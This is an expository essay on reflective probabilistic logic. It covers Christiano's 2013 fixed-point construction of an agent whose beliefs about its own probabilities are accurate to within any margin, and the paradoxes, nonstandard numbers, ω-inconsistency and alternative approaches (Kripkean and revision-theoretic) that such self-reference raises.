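An assignment is an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each sentence, so it is a point in a cube with infinitely many dimensions. Let A be the set of all coherent assignments that give T probability 1. The proof depends on four facts about A.

- A is not empty. T is consistent, so it has a model. Let the symbol P mean anything you like in that model, and give probability 1 to every sentence that is true there and 0 to the rest.
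- A is *convex*: if you mix two assignments in A, taking for instance 40% of one and 60% of the other for every sentence, the mixture is also in A. This is because the conditions for coherence are all equations between sums, and mixing preserves them.
- A is *closed*: if a sequence of assignments in A converges for every sentence, its limit is in A. Each equation involves only a few sentences, so it still holds in the limit.
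- A is *compact*, which here means that every sequence in A has a subsequence that converges to a point in A. Infinitely many members of the sequence must give the first sentence a probability in the same half of the range from 0 to 1. Infinitely many of those must agree on the quarter, and so on. Repeating this for one sentence after another produces a subsequence that converges for all of them.

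The map f sends each assignment Q in A to the set of all assignments in A that give probability 1 to every sentence "a < P('φ') < b" for which Q(φ) lies strictly between a and b. These sentences describe Q, using the symbol P as its name, so the assignments in f(Q) represent agents who believe that P stands for Q. These agents may disagree about almost anything else, including whether P('G') is above or below 0.3 when Q(G) = 0.3.

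For every Q, the set f(Q) is convex and closed for the same reasons as A. To show that it is not empty, we need an agent who believes both T and the list. T places no constraints on the symbol P, so in any model of T we can interpret P as Q and use the truths of that model as before. This doesn't work directly if the model contains only rational numbers and Q(φ) is irrational. But any finite part of the list only requires P('φ') to lie in an interval of positive width, which contains a rational number. By the compactness theorem, a set of sentences is consistent if all its finite parts are, so T and the full list are consistent together.

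The last condition, which takes the place of continuity, is that f has a closed graph. This means that if assignments Q₁, Q₂, Q₃, … converge to Q, and P₁, P₂, P₃, … converge to P, with each Pₙ in f(Qₙ), then P is in f(Q). To check this, take any sentence "a < P('φ') < b" on the list for Q. Since Q(φ) lies strictly inside the interval, so does Qₙ(φ) for all large enough n. For those n, Pₙ gives the sentence probability 1, so the limit P does too.

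The proof needs open intervals at this step. If the intervals were closed, Q(φ) could be exactly 0.3 while every Qₙ(φ) was slightly larger. The list for Q would then include "P('φ') ≤ 0.3", but every Pₙ might give that sentence probability 0. The limit P would then also give it probability 0, so P would not be in f(Q).

Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 fixed-point theorem concerns maps that send each point of a non-empty, compact, convex set to a non-empty, convex subset of that set. If such a map has a closed graph, then some point belongs to the subset it is sent to. Kakutani proved this only for finitely many dimensions, as a commenter on the draft pointed out, but Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg later extended it to infinitely many. Another commenter found the version that the proof needs in Charalambos Aliprantis and Kim Border's textbook *Infinite Dimensional Analysis*.

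The theorem, applied to f, gives an assignment P that belongs to f(P), the set of assignments that give probability 1 to the symbol P standing for P. So whenever P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, P gives probability 1 to "a < P('φ') < b", which is the outer reflection principle.

The theorem guarantees that such an agent exists, but not that an agent could become one by introspection. If an agent starts by giving G probability 0, notices this and corrects itself, it will move to 1, then back to 0, and so on forever.

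### The 30% sentence solved

Any agent that satisfies the outer reflection principle must give G a probability of exactly 0.3. At any other value, the agent would be certain which side of 0.3 P('G') was on, and that is enough for the contradiction. At 0.3 the principle gives it no such certainty, because every open interval around 0.3 contains numbers on both sides of it. The principle then fixes the agent's beliefs about P('G') almost completely:

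| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| P('G') > 0.2999 | 1 |
| P('G') < 0.3 | 0.3 |
| P('G') ≥ 0.3 | 0.7 |
| P('G') < 0.30001 | 1 |

The second line follows from coherence, since "P('G') < 0.3" is equivalent to G. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky has the agent answer that there is "about a 30% chance that I'm a tiny bit under 0.3" and a 70% chance that it is a tiny bit over. The principle doesn't determine how much of the 70% should go to P('G') being exactly 0.3, so his answer is one of many possible ones. Another commenter's friend, a physics student, said that the answer "ought to be like a delta function around 30%", meaning an infinitely narrow spike. This describes the agent's beliefs about P('G') very well.

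For P('G') to be below 0.3 but above 0.29, 0.299, 0.2999 and so on without end, it must be infinitesimally below 0.3. That gap is not an ordinary number, so the agent must give some probability to nonstandard models.

The same reasoning works for any rational threshold above 0 and up to 1. The agent assigns a probability of exactly 0.5 to H, which is equivalent to "P('H') < 0.5". It is therefore only 50% confident in the right answer to whether P(H) is below 0.5, and Caie's paradox shows that no coherent agent can always do better than that. If Alice were an agent of this kind and certain of her boss's rule, she would be exactly 50% confident of her promotion and would not get it, because the rule requires her confidence to be below 50%.

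### Sentences with more than one solution

G's graph steps down while the diagonal goes up, so they can cross only once and G has one solution. A sentence whose graph steps up can have several solutions. One example is a sentence K equivalent to "P('K') > 0.5", which is a *truth-teller*, a sentence that is true if the agent thinks it likely enough.

If P(K) is above 0.5, the agent is certain that P('K') > 0.5, so P(K) = 1. If P(K) is below 0.5, the agent is certain that P('K') < 0.5, so P(K) = 0. If P(K) = 0.5, the agent thinks P('K') is as likely to be just above 0.5 as not. All three values occur, because for each one the existence proof still gives a fixed point when restricted to assignments that give K that value.

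The outer reflection principle therefore does not determine what probability the agent should give K. An agent that gives K probability 1 knows itself as well as an agent that gives it 0, and T provides no reason to prefer either. Averaging does not settle the matter, because an equal mixture of the two agents is coherent and has P(K) = 0.5, but it wrongly assigns probability 1 to the claim that P('K') is close to either 0 or 1. Truth-tellers prompted *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014), which tries to analyse them using a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem.

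It's tempting to dismiss K as a curiosity, but the same freedom affects decisions. A commenter on the 2013 post described an agent with two options. Let J be a sentence equivalent to "P('J') < 0.1", so that P(J) = 0.1. Option A pays 10 if J is false and nothing if J is true, and option B always pays 5. Option A looks better, since it has a 90% chance of paying 10. Suppose, however, that the agent judges each option by the probabilities that it would have given that it chooses that option. Then, the commenter argued, there is an assignment that meets all the conditions of the theorem and makes the agent choose B:

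1. The agent is certain that it will choose B, so "the agent chooses A" has probability 0.
2. By the outer reflection principle, the agent is certain that its probability for choosing A is smaller than any positive rational number. It is certain of the same about its probability for "J is true and the agent chooses A".
3. The probability of J given A is the ratio of these two tiny numbers. The principle says nothing about their ratio, so the agent may believe that it is more than 0.5.
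4. Given that belief, A has an expected payoff below 5, so the agent chooses B, as it was certain it would.

Another commenter had met similar problems and concluded that the principle is too weak for an agent that reasons in this way, but he saw no easy way to strengthen it. If the agent had to have accurate self-knowledge even when supposing that it chooses A, it would also have to suppose that A is not its preferred option, which contradicts its choosing A. He suggested evaluating each option's payoff directly, without conditioning on the choice. When several such agents play a game, they reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. He expected every equilibrium to correspond to some reflective P, though he had not worked through the proof. If he was right, a game with several equilibria would again leave the choice of P open.

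### Other objections to the 2013 draft

Christiano revised the draft as comments came in, with one revision dated 26 March 2013. He presented the result at Harvard that October, as MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) records. The most damaging comment pointed out that the theorem was trivial as first stated, because its reflection principle covered only sentences of L, the language without the symbol P, and so avoided self-reference. One can take any model of T, give each sentence of L probability 1 if it is true there and 0 if it is false, and let P stand for those values.

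Christiano's team agreed at once. The statement said L where it should have said L', but the proof already covered L'. With the prime restored, no assignment of only 0s and 1s works, because P(H) has to be 0.5. By contrast, the consistency proof for RKf, the minimal system of Cieśliński and colleagues, uses such an assignment.

Two of the commenters worked out that the agent must be so uncertain that it gives probability 0 to every complete theory. If a sentence φ has positive probability, we can choose a rational number p between one third and two thirds of that probability. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence ψ equivalent to "φ is true, and P('φ and ψ') < p". The argument that fixed P(G) at 0.3 also fixes P(φ and ψ) at p, so ψ divides φ into two parts, each with at most two thirds of its probability. We can keep dividing each part in the same way. Any complete theory must fall into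 one of the parts at every stage, so its probability is at most 2/3, then 4/9, then 8/27, and so on, which means it must be 0.

The commenter who found the misprint also suspected that the paper "might sneakily introduce a meta-language", a second language for talking about the first. That would be awkward, since the paper is meant as an alternative to Tarski's hierarchy of languages. The suspicion is partly right. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, a later forum post, states that the outer reflection principle belongs to a metalanguage that talks about P. But the metalanguage is needed for less here than in the hierarchy, where no sentence can be about its own truth. L' contains claims about the probability of each of its own sentences, including G, and the agent's opinions about those claims are accurate to within any margin. The metalanguage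 is needed only to state that they are accurate and to prove that such an agent exists.

A more technical worry concerned T's axiom schemas, which are rules that generate an axiom for every formula of L. The comprehension schema of set theory, for example, says that for any set and any property that a formula can express, there is a set of exactly those members that have the property. Since formulas of L cannot mention P, the schemas generate no axioms for formulas that do. An agent that believes T therefore has no guarantee that the sentences on a given list to which it assigns probability above 0.5 form a set. This would matter if the agent wanted to do mathematics about its own beliefs.

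The commenter who raised the problem also proposed a repair. The proof assumes that T has no axioms about P only to show that f(Q) is never empty. So it is enough for T to be consistent, for every coherent Q, with all the facts about Q taken together. Consistency with each fact separately would not be enough, because T might have an axiom that denies the conjunction of two of them. Set theory with the extended schema appears to meet the stronger condition, because comprehension holds for every property in a standard model and so still holds when P is interpreted as Q. Christiano at first thought the commenter was proposing to let every formula define a set without restriction, which would be much riskier. After the misunderstanding was cleared up, he agreed that the repair looked right.

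None of this provides a way to compute P. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in his post, and said that the Löbian obstacle would remain until somebody had both a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that used it. A reader showed that the proof does not depend on the axiom of choice, which removes one sense in which it is non-constructive but doesn't yield an algorithm.

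P would remain uncomputable even if the agent were only nearly certain of facts about its own probabilities, because coherence alone makes P uncomputable. No program can give every theorem of Peano arithmetic more than 0.5 and every sentence that Peano arithmetic refutes less than 0.5. Suppose a program did, and let S be a sentence equivalent to "the program gives S at most 0.5". The program halts on S, so Peano arithmetic can prove what it outputs. If the output is at most 0.5, then S is a theorem and should have received more than 0.5. If the output is above 0.5, then Peano arithmetic refutes S, which should have received less than 0.5.

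A computable agent must therefore settle for less than coherence at any given moment. *A limit computable self reflective distribution* adapts Christiano's proof to get probabilities computable in the limit, meaning that a program can approach the right values by revising its estimates but never establishes how close it is. Arithmetic can define any function of this kind, which also partly answers the commenter who suspected a metalanguage and complained that the paper had not shown P to be definable. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* describes *logical inductors*, which revise their probabilities each day so that no efficient trader betting against them can make unlimited profits at bounded risk. They also become coherent only in the limit, but a program can compute their probabilities for each day.

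## What can such an agent still not believe about itself?

MIRI announced the 2013 result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that a language cannot define its own truth. An agent that satisfies the outer reflection principle is right about each of its own probabilities to within any margin, however small. But it cannot believe that all these probabilities are ordinary numbers, or even tentatively believe that it is coherent and satisfies the principle.

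### Certain of a falsehood

Both limits come from U, the sentence equivalent to "P('U') < 1". The outer principle forces the agent to give U probability 1, which makes U false, so the agent is certain of a false sentence about itself.

A commenter on the 2013 draft noticed this and suspected a worse problem, that P is incoherent. We can prove that P(U) = 1, so perhaps the agent's own theory can prove "P('U') = 1". Not-U would then be a theorem with probability 0, which coherence rules out.

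Christiano replied that the agent's theory cannot prove this. Our proof uses the outer principle as a general law, whereas the agent has only the separate facts that the principle makes it certain of, such as "P('U') > 0.99" and "P('G') < 0.31". Adding all these facts to T cannot produce a contradiction, because a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of them, and a coherent agent that is certain of each is also certain of their conjunction. He added that we should not expect P to behave well on exact statements, since the values it assigns to statements about itself can be off by an infinitesimal amount.

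Another commenter suggested an interpretation under which the agent is right. Suppose it computes its probabilities by successive approximation, with estimates for U of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, …. Let P(U) be the limit, which is 1, and let P('U') stand for the whole sequence. Every estimate is below 1, so in a sense "P('U') < 1" is true even though the limit is 1. A standard construction in logic, the ultrapower, turns such sequences into the numbers of a nonstandard model, where the sequence of differences between 1 and the estimates, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, …, is an infinitesimal. The commenter called the idea "rather handwavy" and didn't know whether it would lead to anything formal.

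### No probability for the ordinary numbers

G forces the agent to give nonstandard models a probability of at least 0.3, and U forces it to give them probability 1. One reader of the 2013 draft guessed that the probability had to be 1, using a sentence equivalent to the claim that its own probability is 0. Benya Fallenstein, who worked with Christiano on these questions, is credited with the general result, which was added to a later draft.

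A complete theory in L' is *standard* if it describes the ordinary natural numbers and interprets P as a function that gives every sentence a real number from 0 to 1. This function need not be the agent's actual P, so the standard theories allow for every possible assignment of such probabilities. If T includes Peano arithmetic, any coherent P that satisfies the outer principle gives probability 0 to every set of standard theories.

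The agent gives probability 0 to each single complete theory anyway, but that does not settle the matter. A dart has probability 0 of hitting any particular point on a board, and may still have probability 1/2 of hitting the left half. The proof therefore has to deal with the standard theories all together:

1. P(U) = 1, so the agent is certain that P('U') < 1.
2. For each n = 1, 2, 3, …, the number 1 lies strictly between 1 − 1/n and 2. By the outer principle, the agent is certain that P('U') > 1 − 1/n.
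3. Treat P as a distribution over complete theories. For each n, the theories that lack the sentence "P('U') > 1 − 1/n" have total probability 0. *Countable additivity* implies that an infinite list of sets with probability 0 has probability 0 altogether. So, with probability 1, a randomly drawn theory contains "P('U') < 1" and every one of the sentences from step 2.
4. In a standard theory, P('U') is an ordinary real number. No such number is below 1 and also above 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on without end, so no standard theory contains all these sentences.

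The agent is therefore certain of a gap between P('U') and 1 that is larger than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. Since arithmetic proves that every positive fraction is larger than 1/n for some natural number n, the agent must believe in natural numbers that are infinite.

The infinite numbers need not cause any mistakes in pure arithmetic. The existence theorem requires only that T be consistent, so T can include every true sentence about the natural numbers. Nonstandard models can also satisfy all of these sentences. With such a T, the infinite numbers lead to false beliefs only about sentences that mention P.

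### An infinite lottery

Step 3 is the only step of the proof that combines infinitely many claims, so it is the natural step to question for anyone who wants to keep the ordinary numbers. If a lottery has one ticket for each natural number and every ticket has the same chance of winning, that chance must be 0, since enough copies of any positive number add up to more than 1. Countable additivity forbids such a lottery, because some ticket is sure to win but infinitely many zeros add up to 0. *Finite additivity* allows it, because it applies only to finitely many alternatives at a time. Cieśliński and colleagues point out that scepticism about countable additivity for degrees of belief has a long history, and cite the statistician Bruno de Finetti.

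We can spread the agent's probability over standard theories if we require only finite additivity. Let T₀ be the set of sentences that belong to every standard theory, and take a coherent P that gives T₀ probability 1 and satisfies the outer principle. T₀ contains axioms about P, but the repaired existence proof allows them because the ordinary numbers together with any coherent Q form a model of T₀. Let μ assign P(φ) to the set of standard theories that contain φ.

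The function μ gives each set only one number. If φ and ψ belong to exactly the same standard theories, then every standard theory contains φ ↔ ψ. So T₀ contains it too, and P(φ) = P(ψ). The function is also additive. If no standard theory contains both φ and ψ, then T₀ contains ¬(φ ∧ ψ), so P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ). By the outer principle, whenever a < P(φ) < b, μ assigns 1 to the set of standard theories that contain "a < P('φ') < b".

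We can see the lottery in μ by sorting the standard theories in which U is true by the gap between P('U') and 1. The first class contains the theories with gaps above 1/2, the second contains those with gaps above 1/3 and up to 1/2, and so on. Every positive gap falls in some class, yet μ assigns 0 to each class and 1 to their union.

Since μ agrees with P on every sentence, the construction changes only our description of the agent's beliefs, not its bets. A bookmaker who could make infinitely many bets could still exploit the agent. The agent is certain of U, so it will pay 99 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if U is true. It will also sell a dollar ticket on the first class for half a cent, one on the second class for a quarter of a cent, and so on, for a total of one cent. If U is true and the gap is an ordinary number, the agent wins a dollar on U and pays out a dollar on one class.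 If U is false, no ticket pays. Either way the agent loses 98 cents. No finite series of bets on these tickets has the same effect.

### ω-inconsistency

A theory is *ω-inconsistent* if it proves that some number has a certain property, but also proves separately, for each ordinary number, that the number lacks it. For example, a theory of a lottery with infinitely many tickets might prove "some ticket wins" and also prove "ticket 0 loses", "ticket 1 loses" and so on for every ticket. No contradiction follows, because a proof can use only finitely many of these sentences, but they cannot all be true of the ordinary numbers.

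The sentences the 2013 agent is certain of are ω-inconsistent. For each n, it is certain that the gap between P('U') and 1 is smaller than 1/n, but it is also certain that the gap is larger than 1/n for some n.

One might hope to prevent this by making countable additivity a law of the agent's own language. Cieśliński and colleagues do so in a system called RKσ. It resembles their minimal system RKf but uses the real numbers in place of the rationals and adds one axiom:

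P('some number has F') = the limit, as n grows, of P('0 has F, or 1 has F, …, or n has F').

The axiom rules out the lottery beliefs. If each ticket has probability 0 of winning, so does every finite group of tickets, and by the axiom "some ticket wins" must also have probability 0. The 2013 agent violates this axiom even though its P is countably additive over complete theories, because "some number has F" can be true in a nonstandard theory only because a nonstandard number has F.

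Yet RKσ is ω-inconsistent. Cieśliński and colleagues show this by adapting an argument by Vann McGee, which shows that Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard's theory of truth is also ω-inconsistent. An agent is 1-certain of a sentence if it is certain of that sentence, 2-certain if it is certain that it is 1-certain of the sentence, and so on. Let M be a sentence equivalent to "for some n, the agent is not n-certain of M".

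1. Suppose M is false. Then the agent is n-certain of M for every n.
2. Being 2-certain, the agent gives probability 0 to not being 1-certain. Being 3-certain, it gives probability 0 to not being 2-certain, and so on. By the new axiom, it gives probability 0 to failing at any level at all, and so to M.
3. But the agent is also 1-certain of M, so M has probability 1. This is a contradiction, so the system has proved M.
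4. By necessitation, the system proves that the agent is 1-certain of M. Applying the rule again proves that the agent is 2-certain, then 3-certain, and so on.

For each n, RKσ proves that the agent is n-certain of M. It also proves M, which means that for some n the agent is not n-certain of M.

RKσ is still consistent, because any single proof applies necessitation only finitely many times, and each version of the system that limits the number of applications has a natural model. All of RKσ's purely mathematical theorems are true, and it can prove at least as much arithmetic as a theory that builds up sets of numbers in infinitely many stages. Cieśliński and colleagues nevertheless reject it, because they consider ω-inconsistency "almost as bad as full inconsistency". They leave open whether the problem would go away if self-referring sentences were not assigned probabilities.

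Their verdict is reasonable for a system that philosophers would use to test other principles, because a system whose theorems cannot all be true is unreliable for that purpose. The 2013 agent has a different purpose, and its infinitesimal errors never matter if it only ever needs to know whether one of its probabilities is within 0.01 of some number.

An agent's approximate self-knowledge can mislead it when it generalises. For example, a search might go through n = 1, 2, 3, … and stop at the first n for which P('U') is at most 1 − 1/n. The agent is certain that the search will stop, but for each specific n it is also certain that the search will not have stopped by then. Since P(U) is 1, the search never stops, so the agent is right about every step but wrong about the outcome. Approximate self-knowledge is therefore safe for plans with a fixed deadline, but not for plans that only have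 to succeed eventually.

### Believing the reflection principle

The outer reflection principle is true of the agent, but the agent need not believe it. To ask whether it does, we need a version in its own language. This is the *inner reflection principle*:

for all sentences φ and all rational numbers a and b, if a < P('φ') < b, then P('a < P('φ') < b') = 1.

Every P in this law is the symbol P, so the law is a single sentence of L', and the agent assigns it a probability. Logicians had already shown that no coherent agent can satisfy the outer principle and be certain of the inner one. A later result shows that such an agent must give probability 0 to the claim that it is both coherent and obeys the inner principle. The proof uses only U. Let C be the sentence of L' for "P is coherent", and let R be the inner reflection principle.

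1. Assume C and R, and suppose that P('U') < 1. By R, P gives probability 1 to "P('U') < 1".
2. That sentence is equivalent to U, so by C the two have the same probability. Then P('U') = 1, which contradicts the supposition.
3. So C and R together imply that P('U') = 1, and hence that U is false.
4. The agent must therefore give "C and R" no more probability than it gives not-U. By the outer principle, P(U) = 1, so not-U has probability 0, and so does "C and R".

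An agent that is certain of its own coherence is therefore certain that it violates a law it actually obeys. In the case of U, it expects the violation to be infinitesimal. It believes that P('U') is infinitesimally less than 1, and so that it also assigns "P('U') < 1" a probability infinitesimally less than 1, where the law requires exactly 1.

The agent could give up the outer principle and believe the inner one, since there is reportedly a coherent P that is certain of both C and R. By steps 1 to 3, such an agent is certain that P('U') = 1 and certain that U is false, so its actual probability for U is 0. It believes that it knows its own probabilities perfectly, but it is wrong about its probability for U by the largest possible margin. The outer principle is therefore the better one to keep for an agent that has to act on its self-knowledge.

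The impossibility result ended an attempt, involving Christiano and Fallenstein, to use reflective oracles to build a probabilistic logic that could reason about itself. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. The hope was that the agent would give its own reflection principle, R, a positive probability. Conditioning on R would then produce an agent that believed it, and each repetition might add more reflective strength. Logicians strengthen arithmetic in a similar way by adding the statement that arithmetic is consistent, then the statement that the enlarged system is consistent, and so on. But the probability of φ given R is P(φ and R) divided by P(R), and an agent that is certain of its own coherence has P(R) = 0, so it cannot condition on R even once.

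### Allowing a tolerance

One commenter suggested weakening the inner principle by a small tolerance ε. If a < P('φ') < b, the agent would only have to be certain that P('φ') lies between a − ε and b + ε. U would then no longer cause a problem, because with a tolerance of 0.01 the agent only has to be certain that P('U') is below 1.01, which is true of any probability.

A reply showed that if one also relaxes "certain" to "more than 1 − ε confident", the outer principle makes the agent certain of the law for any particular φ, a and b. Let X be the sentence "a − ε < P('φ') < b + ε". If the agent thought the law might fail here, it would give positive probability to "a < P('φ') < b, but P('X') is at most 1 − ε".

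- Since P('φ') has a positive probability of lying between a and b, the contrapositive of the outer principle places P(φ) between a and b inclusive.
- P(φ) then lies strictly inside the wider interval, so the agent is certain of X.
- Since P(X) = 1, the agent is certain that P('X') is more than 1 − ε, and so cannot give positive probability to its being at most 1 − ε.

The agent can trust itself, approximately, about any sentence it can name. The commenters also wanted it to be certain of a single general statement covering every φ, a and b. Being certain of each case does not guarantee this, just as someone could be certain that each ticket in an infinite lottery will lose without being certain that they all will.

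The reply's author remembered that Christiano had a proof that the general statement is impossible when ε is small enough, but not how it went. A further comment gave the main idea, which was to build a liar sentence from a Lipschitz function with no approximate fixed point. A Lipschitz function is one whose output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Every such function from a line segment to itself leaves some point unmoved, but in infinitely many dimensions some of them move every point by at least a minimum distance. Presumably the sentences would describe one another's probabilities through such a function, so that no assignment of probabilities could be even roughly right about all of them. The commenter warned that the argument might rule out only a slightly stronger principle, and invited someone to check it and write it up.

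Another suggestion was to let ε vary with the sentence. The reply was that this might work, but there was no obvious rule for choosing ε for each sentence.

These results and claims have very different standing:

| Can a coherent P satisfy the outer principle and also … | Answer | Support |
|---|---|---|
| be certain of its own coherence? | Yes | Claimed, without a written proof |
| give positive probability to its coherence and the inner principle together? | No | Proved |
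| be certain of each single case of the law with both tolerances? | Yes | Proved |
| be certain of that law for all sentences at once, with a small fixed ε? | Probably not | An unchecked idea for a proof |
| be certain of it with an ε that depends on the sentence? | Unknown | A suggestion only |

No written proof was given, either, for the claim that an agent can be certain of its coherence and of the inner principle if it gives up the outer one.

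The impossibility of inner reflection matters very little to an agent that needs only approximate answers about particular sentences. It matters much more when the agent has to endorse a way of reasoning without knowing which sentences it will lead to, as it must when it trusts a successor.

### Being right on average

Christiano also asked whether an agent could believe a weaker law about expected values, which are averages weighted by probability. Under this law, the agent's expectation of its own expectation of any quantity equals its actual expectation of that quantity. For a sentence φ, this means that the agent's expected value for P('φ') is P(φ). According to a later proof, an agent can satisfy this law and be certain that it does, at least for quantities that its theory proves are well defined and lie within fixed bounds.

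The proof again uses Kakutani's theorem. For each assignment Q, it requires agents whose beliefs about the symbol P match Q and whose confidence in the law increases as Q comes closer to satisfying it. Under the outer principle there may be no such agents, because an agent that believes P stands for exactly Q must give the law probability 0 if Q violates it even slightly.

If an agent's beliefs about the symbol only have to match Q on average, the agent can be confident of the law even when Q doesn't quite satisfy it. Suppose the expected value of some quantity is 0.5 under Q and 0.4 under a nearby assignment that satisfies the law. The agent can be 90% confident that the symbol stands for the nearby assignment and 10% confident that it stands for one with an expectation of 1.4. The average is then 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1.4 = 0.5, as required, and the agent is at least 90% confident of the law.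 An expectation of 1.4 is impossible if the quantity can only lie between 0 and 1, so the proof needs a theory that does not rule out such values for the symbol in advance. The agent's confidence in the law can approach 1 as Q gets closer to satisfying it, and is 1 at the fixed point.

Sam Eisenstat pointed out a significant gap in an earlier version of the proof, and nobody had vetted the corrected version when it appeared. Even if the corrected proof is right, the law is much weaker than the outer principle, because large errors can cancel out. For example, an agent could give the truth-teller K a probability of 0.5 but think it equally likely that P('K') is 0 or 1. It would be right on average without knowing its own probability for K. That does no harm if a decision depends only on the average, but an agent that must know whether its confidence has passed some threshold could be badly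 wrong.

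## How else can sentences about one's own credence be handled?

The open-interval approach has the strange drawback that the agent is certain that there are infinite numbers. Philosophers who study the same sentences have mostly given up something else. H, the sentence equivalent to "P('H') < 0.5", is a convenient test case for their proposals. The open-interval agent gives it a credence of exactly 0.5.

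### Leaving some probabilities open

Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth starts from the way we evaluate sentences. To evaluate "'0 = 0' is true", we first have to evaluate "0 = 0", which causes no difficulty because it doesn't mention truth. But evaluating the liar sentence requires first evaluating that same sentence, so we never finish. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) extends this idea to sentences about probability.

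The construction needs a set of possible worlds and, for each world, a measure of how likely the agent in that world considers each of them. In Campbell-Moore's example, someone draws a ball from an urn with 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls, and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. There are three worlds, one for each colour. In the blue and red worlds, the agent gives each of those two worlds probability 1/2. Evaluation then proceeds in stages:

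1. Sentences that mention neither truth nor probability get their values. "The ball is blue" is true in the blue world and false in the other two.
2. Claims about the probabilities of those sentences come next. "The probability of blue is 1/2" becomes true in the blue and red worlds.
3. In the same two worlds, "the agent is certain that the probability of blue is 1/2" becomes true.

At any stage, a sentence may have a truth value in some worlds and not in others. Suppose an agent considers three worlds equally likely, and φ is true in one, false in another and has no value yet in the third. Whatever value φ gets in the third world, its probability will be at least 1/3 and at most 2/3. So "P('φ') ≥ 0.3" is already true and "P('φ') ≥ 0.7" is already false, but "P('φ') ≥ 0.5" has no value yet.

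Later stages add values and never change old ones, so the process eventually stops adding values, perhaps after infinitely many stages. H still has no value at that point, because we could call it true only after finding it false in worlds with a total probability above 0.5, and false only after finding it true in worlds with a total probability of at least 0.5. Neither ever happens, so H stays open in every world, and its probability is the whole range from 0 to 1.

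The truth-teller K, equivalent to "P('K') > 0.5", also stays open. If we had started with K true in every world, or false in every world, K would have kept that value in every round. But starting with no values gives K a natural default, whereas the outer reflection principle allowed K a probability of 0, 0.5 or 1 and gave no reason to choose among them.

In exchange, the agent is no longer certain of an elementary law of logic. In this semantics, "A or B" becomes true only when one of its parts does, so "H or 0 = 0" has probability 1, but "H or not-H" has a probability range from 0 to 1. Campbell-Moore's thesis develops another version in which a set of probability functions represents the agent's credences. The functions disagree about H, but each gives "H or not-H" probability 1.

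### Introspection with a truth predicate

Campbell-Moore completes the construction by turning it into an ordinary classical model, in which no claim still open counts as true. The claim "P('H') ≥ 0.5" is open, so in this model the agent does not have a credence of at least 0.5 in H. The usual law of negative introspection would require the agent to be certain of this, but "P('H') is not at least 0.5" is H itself, and the agent is not certain of H.

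Campbell-Moore therefore states the law with a truth predicate:

if "P('φ') is not at least a" is *true*, then the agent is certain that P('φ') is not at least a.

A matching law covers "P('φ') is at least a". Here "true" is a predicate of the agent's own language and applies only to sentences that received the value true during the construction. H did not receive that value, so the law does not constrain the agent in this case. Both laws hold for any agent that, in each world, gives probability 1 to the worlds in which it has the same measure as in that world.

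The strategy comes from Johannes Stern, who applied it to laws about necessity. He argues that we should use the truth predicate, not other predicates alone, to move between a sentence and its quotation. Keeping only the positive law, which holds here even without the truth predicate, would also restore consistency, but Campbell-Moore considers that unsystematic. The agent learns nothing about its credence in H from either repair.

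The minimal system RKf cannot include positive introspection, but this semantics can, because it has no rule of necessitation. A sentence can hold in the finished model and still be open, in which case the agent need not be certain of it.

The construction also avoids the infinite numbers, because every world contains only the ordinary ones. If the measures are countably additive, the lower and upper ends of the ranges obey the infinite additivity law that the open-interval agent violates. Campbell-Moore gives axioms for the semantics, but her completeness proof adds a rule that no computer could apply, because it infers "every number has F" from infinitely many premises, one for each number.

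Leaving H open is easier than leaving Alice's promotion open. In Campbell-Moore's version, the boss will promote Alice if and only if she lacks a degree of belief of at least 1/2 that he will. If her credence is a range from 0 to 1, she has no such degree of belief, so he will promote her. Alice can follow this argument too, which seems to give her a reason to be confident that he will. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational agent should suspend judgment about the probabilistic liar. This proposal seems to face the same difficulty, because a boss who promotes Alice for lacking confidence will presumably also promote her for suspending judgment.

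One possible reply is that Alice's state of mind is itself indeterminate. Caie (2011) argues in *Paradox and Belief* that anyone who gives up classical logic because of the liar should be prepared to give it up for statements about beliefs too. According to Caie, we should prefer, other things being equal, the description of an agent that makes it most rational, and in paradoxical cases that description violates classical logic. On this view, the right response to the liar is a state of mind in which "the agent believes the liar sentence" has the same non-classical status as the liar sentence itself. For Alice, this would mean that "she is at least 50% confident" has no classical truth value, and presumably that "she will be promoted" has none either. The second claim is hard to accept, since by next month she will either have the new job or not.

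### Revising again and again

One can keep both classical logic and single values if the values are allowed to keep changing. The *revision theory*, which began as a theory of truth, starts with a guess about which sentences are true, uses the guess to evaluate every sentence, takes the results as the next guess, and repeats. *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth* (Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2019) connects this theory with probability. A chapter of Campbell-Moore's thesis applies revision to sentences about probability.

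In one version from the thesis, the probability of a sentence is the fraction of earlier stages at which it was true. If P('H') starts at 0, the sequence begins like this:

| Stage | P('H') | Is H true? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | No |
| 2 | 1/2 | No |
| 3 | 1/3 | Yes |
| 4 | 1/2 | No |
| 5 | 2/5 | Yes |
| 6 | 1/2 | No |
| 7 | 3/7 | Yes |

H keeps switching between true and false, but the fractions approach 1/2, the value that the outer reflection principle gives. From some stage on, "0.49 < P('H') < 0.51" is always true, so its probability approaches 1, which is also its value under that principle. The same holds for every other open interval around 0.5.

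U, the sentence equivalent to "P('U') < 1", gets the values 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, .... After stage 1, U is true at every finite stage because the value is always below 1, although the limit is 1. A commenter on the 2013 draft had something very similar in mind when he suggested that an agent certain of U might be right about a sequence of estimates.

But the sequence continues past the limit. The limiting values become a new guess, and we evaluate every sentence again. P('U') is now exactly 1, so U is false, and a new count of stages gives 0, 1/2, 2/3 and so on. The thesis extends the sequence through one limit after another. Hannes Leitgeb had earlier stopped at the first limit, where his probabilities violate the same infinite additivity law as the open-interval agent's.

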